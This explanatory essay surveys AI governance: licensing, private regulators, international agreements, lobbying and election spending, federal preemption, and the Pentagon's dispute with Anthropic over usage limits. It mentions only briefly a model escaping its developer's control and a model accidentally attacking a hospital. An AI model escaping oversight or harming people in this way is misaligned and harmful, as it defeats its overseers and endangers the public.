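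A small team may still be enough, since there are only about five frontier laboratories by the institute's count. Placing ten government evaluators in each, at $1 million a year per person, would cost $50 million, half the proposed budget. METR learned a good deal about Anthropic with a quarter of that number. Hiring fifty such people would be harder than paying them, because qualified evaluators are few and in demand everywhere.

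Guha and colleagues' warning about competition applies most strongly to a broad licence that covers every start-up. Proposals that cover only models above a very high threshold avoid most of the problem, but would miss a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. Guha and colleagues also advised collecting reports first. California and Europe now do this in part, but the attack on Hugging Face fell outside California's definition of an incident. Waiting for better information therefore works only if the reporting rules cover the incidents that matter.

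### Letting private regulators compete

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes another way to deal with the shortage of expertise. Governments would set the outcome they want, such as a maximum rate for some kind of accident, and license private firms to achieve it. Every developer would have to buy the services of one of these firms, which would write the detailed rules, inspect its clients and could discipline them. The government would check whether the firms meet the target and revoke the licences of those that don't.

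Private regulators could pay for scarce experts and would have a reason to invent cheaper and better tests. But developers would want to hire the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark's proposal relies on the government to prevent this, so officials would still need enough skill to recognise a bad regulator, though less than to test every model.

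How the government pays private regulators matters too. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, models different ways to do it. In the model, if a regulator is paid only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies learn to behave safely when it monitors them closely, so it earns less and stops investing in better tests. The paper recommends paying regulators regularly and withholding the money from any that miss a danger they should have found.

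The FRONTIER Act would take a cautious step in this direction by having the government license verification organisations. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, and Congress would receive a yearly report on whether the organisations were independent of the industry. But each developer would choose its own verifier, an arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. The institute suggests that with so few AI laboratories, government-run testing could be faster and more independent.

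Aviation shows the risk of delegating safety checks. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and Boeing played down a new flight-control system. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An outside verifier of AI models would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, but officials who never test models themselves may lose the ability to tell when the verifier is wrong.

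### Whether national rules move the race abroad

If a national licensing rule applies to everyone who sells in the country, a developer can't escape it by moving its head office. European law already works this way, and few companies would give up American customers to avoid three months of tests. The rule doesn't cover a model that a foreign company sells only elsewhere, and it is hard to enforce on one that people can download from a foreign website.

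The risk that foreign rivals will catch up is a stronger worry than the risk that companies will move abroad. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of foreign ones that face no comparable tests. A three-month check before release would cut their lead in products available to customers to six months, but they could keep developing their next model during the check. A three-month halt in training would cut their lead in development itself to six months. Licensing releases would therefore do much less strategic harm to a country with a small lead than licensing training, but it would not prevent accidents inside the laboratory.

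Whether the lost lead matters depends on the danger. The case for holding back is weaker when the danger is misuse, which a foreign model could also make possible, than when it is a model escaping its developer's control. The same distinction applies to companies that match a rival's lower standards. Most models of AI races suggest that a government that stops its own companies from cutting corners also stops their closest rivals from doing so.

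The "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies have signed, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. An international agreement on pacing would need each side to check the other. Limits on large training runs would probably be easier to verify than promises about how a model behaves, because inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use more easily than they can tell what a piece of software is for.

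### What governments have put in writing

The British government has proposed the most ambitious agreement, which nobody has signed yet. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. These are mostly the subjects of disclosure law, and the announcement did not commit any country to licensing models. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter, so British law may wait for the compact.

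The United States and China have discussed AI but put little in writing. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. In November, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Trump said afterward that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

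The two countries have agreed on such a sentence before. When President Biden met Xi in November 2024, both governments publicly stated that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement had no means of verification, but each government can quote it to the other. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a secure line to Beijing for AI emergencies, modelled on the Cold War "red phone", according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The line would help if an American model attacked a Chinese hospital by accident and Beijing had to decide within hours whether the attack was deliberate. It would not show either government whether the other was testing its models.

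## Who shapes the rules: lobbying, elections and government pressure

Disclosure, liability and licensing rules can make companies serve the public only if the rules serve the public. Regulated companies usually know the technology better than the officials who write the rules, and they can pay for lobbyists, research and election advertising. Some of that influence improves the law, because a rule that ignores how models work will fail. When it shifts the law towards the companies' interests at the public's expense, the result is regulatory capture.

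Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. By this definition, neither a bad law that no company wanted nor a good law that companies lobbied for is capture. Anyone who suspects capture therefore has to show what the public lost when the text changed and who got it changed.

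According to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed required AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue to make sure their models created no unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion. Governor Hochul's amendments of March 2026 brought the text close to California's law, which has no such requirement. Between the bill's passage and the amendments, an industry-funded group began a multimillion-dollar campaign against its sponsor, Alex Bores.

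The public lost some protection, a result that people in the industry wanted. But Hochul's stated complaint was that the duties were too vague, and companies do save effort when two states require the same documents. To prove capture, a critic would need evidence such as a company's letter proposing the wording she adopted.

### How companies influence policy

Companies try to influence policy mostly in private, so in January and February 2024 Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews, of 40 to 60 minutes, with people who had seen it happen. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks in the United States, the European Union and Britain. None of them worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviewer showed them a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

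| Channel | Interviews that named it (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation will let China win |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Paying for laboratories, or lending computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
| Status | 7 | Treating company engineers as the only real experts |
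| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsoring articles and events |

Agenda-setting means influencing which questions officials ask. One tactic is to move the debate into technical detail, where the company has all the figures. The former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Some interviewees also worried that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments were setting the agenda for regulation. Lawmakers can base a law on a company's promises, but they may then never consider anything stricter.

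AI companies can also gain influence through people who have worked in government. Cédric O, a former high-level French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. The interviewees disagreed about how much such moves mattered in 2024, but several expected them to matter more once there were rules to interpret, because most AI experts have ties to the industry.

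Much of the public debate about regulatory capture concerns large companies that want strict rules to keep out small competitors. Most of the interviewees feared instead that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed using regulation against competitors, and one of those thought the idea made no sense when a single training run costs billions of dollars.

Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They made that judgement almost three years ago, before SB 53, the EU's duties for general-purpose models and the industry's large election funds. The sample was also small and not random, and the interviews measure which channels of influence experts notice rather than which ones change laws. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they might not have agreed on which outcomes go against the public interest.

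An accusation of regulatory capture can itself be a lobbying tactic. *Reverse regulatory capture* describes how companies that want no rules call every proposed rule a gift to their biggest competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a more serious version of the argument, that hasty regulation may expose the public to a subtler and longer-lasting danger than the technology itself. That risk is real, but it is a better reason for careful drafting and well-staffed regulators than for having no law.

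Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government, funding for researchers that doesn't come from the industry, and stricter limits on moving between government and company jobs. They also recommend giving civil society earlier access, because the first draft determines much of what follows. Most interviewees doubted that disclosure alone would be enough.

### Lobbying in Washington

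Between July and September 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic's spending equaled about 16 minutes of its sales that quarter. Each amount was a company record, though Nvidia used a different accounting method, so its figure isn't strictly comparable.

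Older technology companies spend far more on lobbying than AI companies do. In 2025 Meta spent $26.29 million, Alphabet $16.62 million and Microsoft $10.1 million, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year*. Those totals also cover issues such as antitrust and children's online safety. The AI companies are catching up. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. In Brussels, two campaign groups counted 890 full-time lobbyists for the digital industry in 2025, compared with about 720 members of the European Parliament, according to *Gegen Regulierung*.

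These figures are a poor guide to influence. Washington lobbying filings list the bills a company discussed but not what it asked for. Anthropic's latest filing includes export controls on chips and a bill that would make data-centre companies pay more of their own electricity costs. Amodei has long argued for export controls on safety grounds, but they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, and the filing doesn't show which reason its lobbyists gave.

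Lobbying filings also do not measure access to officials. Lau and colleagues recount that in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with the president. Huang, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council on AI, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

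### The industry's two election funds

In August 2025, investors and executives set up Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants a single, light federal framework for AI. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Public First, founded by two former members of Congress, supports candidates who want stricter rules. Its fundraising arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The counts in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

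| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | At least $54m | More than $63m |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8m against him | $15m for him |

Leading the Future has a better success rate than Public First, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Most of its riskier choices lost. Money doesn't decide these races by itself. Public First spent nearly twice as much on Bores as the other side did, and he still lost his June primary.

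The spending may have more effect on politicians who never become targets. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, argued that Leading the Future meant to frighten lawmakers away from AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. A legislator with no strong views on AI could reasonably see the $8 million spent against Bores and decide to work on something else. Not every lawmaker was deterred, though. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI law, and Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's, both won seats in the House with Public First's help.

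Voters learned little about AI policy from some of this advertising. Leading the Future's first advertisement for a Texas Republican didn't mention AI. Its advertisement against Bores linked him to groups funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, a claim Popular Information found to be inaccurate. Both networks also largely withdrew from close contests after the primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

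### What companies say and what they support

A company's general statements about regulation are easy to compare with its conduct when a particular bill is on the table.

| Company | In public | On actual rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Called for licensing in 2023 and wrote in 2026 that no one company should shape AI's future | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In 2025 it asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead of its own rules |
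| Anthropic | Asks for laws that bind every frontier developer | Objected to the first SB 1047, and wrote that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Endorsed SB 53 in 2025 |
| Meta | Signed the September 2026 accord on controls and audits | Opposed SB 1047, refused to sign the EU's code of practice and set up a super PAC partly to counter state AI rules |

Of the three companies, OpenAI has the largest gap between its statements and its actions. Brockman's donations are his own, not the company's, but he signed the September accord on OpenAI's behalf while his money supported a campaign against state regulation. That month he also backed out of giving the network another $25 million, the New York Times reported. Meta's lobbying has been the most self-interested of the three, if Issue One is right that Meta tried to add legal immunity from child-safety claims to the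 proposed Kids Online Safety Act.

Anthropic's actions match its statements most closely, but the law it endorsed mostly required what it was already doing. The former congressional staffer Wei interviewed said a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that competitors have to pay for them too. The public can still gain from such a law. Anthropic's support would be more convincing for a rule that made it spend money on something its rivals had already paid for.

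### One national rule or fifty state ones

The companies' largest common goal has been federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to achieve it through a budget bill provision that would have denied some federal broadband money to states that regulated AI heavily. Eight large technology companies spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of that year, according to Minkin's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December Republican leaders gave up on adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025).

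President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and threatening their broadband funding. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, replied that an executive order can't block states (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). He was broadly right, since the power to override state law in this way belongs to Congress. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Roll Call that the main objection to the 2025 ban had been that "you can't preempt something with nothing" (*What to watch from Trump's national AI standard*, 2026).

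In 2026 proposals to limit state AI laws began to include requirements for developers. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, while leaving them free to regulate its use. In exchange, large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan rewrote in November to override only weaker state rules.

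The difference between the two versions is easiest to see in a single duty. New York will require developers to report an incident within 72 hours. Suppose Congress set a limit of 15 days:

- If the federal law is a ceiling, New York's deadline disappears and every developer has 15 days.
- If the federal law is a floor, New York keeps its 72 hours, and states that had no deadline get one of 15 days.

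Companies prefer a federal ceiling because they could then follow one rule everywhere. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, complained at a panel on 1 December that some online safety laws make companies check users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. He added that such costs fall hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Trump argues that a patchwork of fifty regimes would let China catch up. There is also a principled case for handling catastrophic risk nationally, since a model released in one state is available in all of them.

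At the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, accepted the last point but wanted states to keep control of matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He said states acted because Congress hadn't, and that Congress can learn from what they try. He called three years "a lifetime in AI". The attack on Hugging Face supports his view, because it exposed a gap in California's definition of an incident, and no state could have closed a gap like that during a three-year freeze.

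A single federal ceiling could also make capture easier, because companies would need to weaken only one law, which states could not then repair. Weakening fifty sets of state rules would take many wins, although a small state's legislature may be easier to overwhelm than Congress. The argument that a patchwork of state laws hurts start-ups applies only weakly to frontier safety laws, because their heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

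States can also give way without preemption. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before a court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). AP reported that by 4 December Congress had still not agreed on whether to override state laws.

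### What voters want

Polls show a gap between AI policy and public opinion, which is consistent with lobbyists having moved policy away from what the public wants. In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI had been developing "too fast". In a Quinnipiac University poll that month, more than seven in ten voters said they preferred candidates who backed stricter AI guardrails, according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. The White House still preferred companies to police themselves.

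The wording of the questions limits what these results can support. Someone may think AI is moving "too fast" because of jobs, electricity prices or fear of extinction, and each worry calls for a different law. Respondents can also favor "stricter guardrails" without giving anything up. A 2025 Gallup question did include a tradeoff. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep regulating AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". But Gallup combined safety with data security, which is popular by itself, and didn't ask people to choose between a federal and a state rule.

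In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, and several of them called the result a mandate to regulate AI. NBC's exit poll provides some evidence for this: 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice, and two thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. Democrats in Texas and Ohio campaigned on unease about data centres and beat Republican incumbents, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler).

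But the exit-poll question combined AI with data centres, so it counted voters angry about electricity bills together with those worried about rogue models. Voters could also call several issues a major factor. HR NEWS notes that in polls before the election, AI did not rank high among the issues that decide votes. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and Trump's ratings on the economy were already poor in late 2025. The results show that supporting AI regulation is politically safe, and perhaps helpful, but not that voters chose licensing over audits or a federal floor over a ceiling.

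### When the government wants fewer limits

Elected officials can also want things from AI companies that the public may not want. The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and that July it signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic. In September 2025 the department insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up every restriction except those on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

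The talks failed, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws meant to protect military systems from sabotage and infiltration. No American company had publicly received the label before, according to *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. The designation bars military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, and Anthropic's executives said it could cost the company billions of dollars.

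The government argued that it was responding to the company's refusal of contract terms, not to its opinions. It argued that a supplier that builds its own limits into a model might leave commanders unsure what the model will do, or disable a system during an operation. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

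Anthropic answered that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, Amodei accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. He also argued that current AI systems are too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

The company sued twice, once for each law, and the courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She found that officials wanted to make a public example of the company and had no real basis for believing it would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington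 upheld the other designation two to one. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, wrote that openly enforcing agreed restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law describes.

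Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

The case for leaving such decisions to government rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but the public does not elect Anthropic's directors. If each supplier could forbid uses it disliked, defence policy would depend on a few executives, some of whom might withhold help from a policy that most people support. Korinek and Balwit's warning about the altruist who answers to nobody applies to what a company refuses to do as well as to what it builds.

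One argument for letting AI companies limit how their models are used is that a standard of "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does, and AI can make mass surveillance cheap before legislators decide to limit it. Another is that the developer may know better than the buyer how often its model fails. A third is that a government that is free to buy elsewhere loses nothing when one company refuses to sell for a particular purpose.

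These views conflict less than they appear to in the lawsuits. A government can decide how its army fights and still let a supplier decline some work, provided the contract sets the limits before anyone relies on the model. Cancelling Anthropic's contract would have respected both principles. The government went further by barring other contractors from using Claude in their defence work, which gives every AI company a reason to keep quiet about uses it thinks are dangerous. This also matters for several other checks on companies that depend on developers being frank with officials.

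The episode is also rare evidence of a company keeping a limit when doing so was expensive, whether or not one agrees with the limit. But Anthropic's refusal restricts only Anthropic's model. If a rival accepts "all lawful uses", the people the limit was meant to protect are no safer. Only Congress could apply the limit to every supplier and to the department itself.
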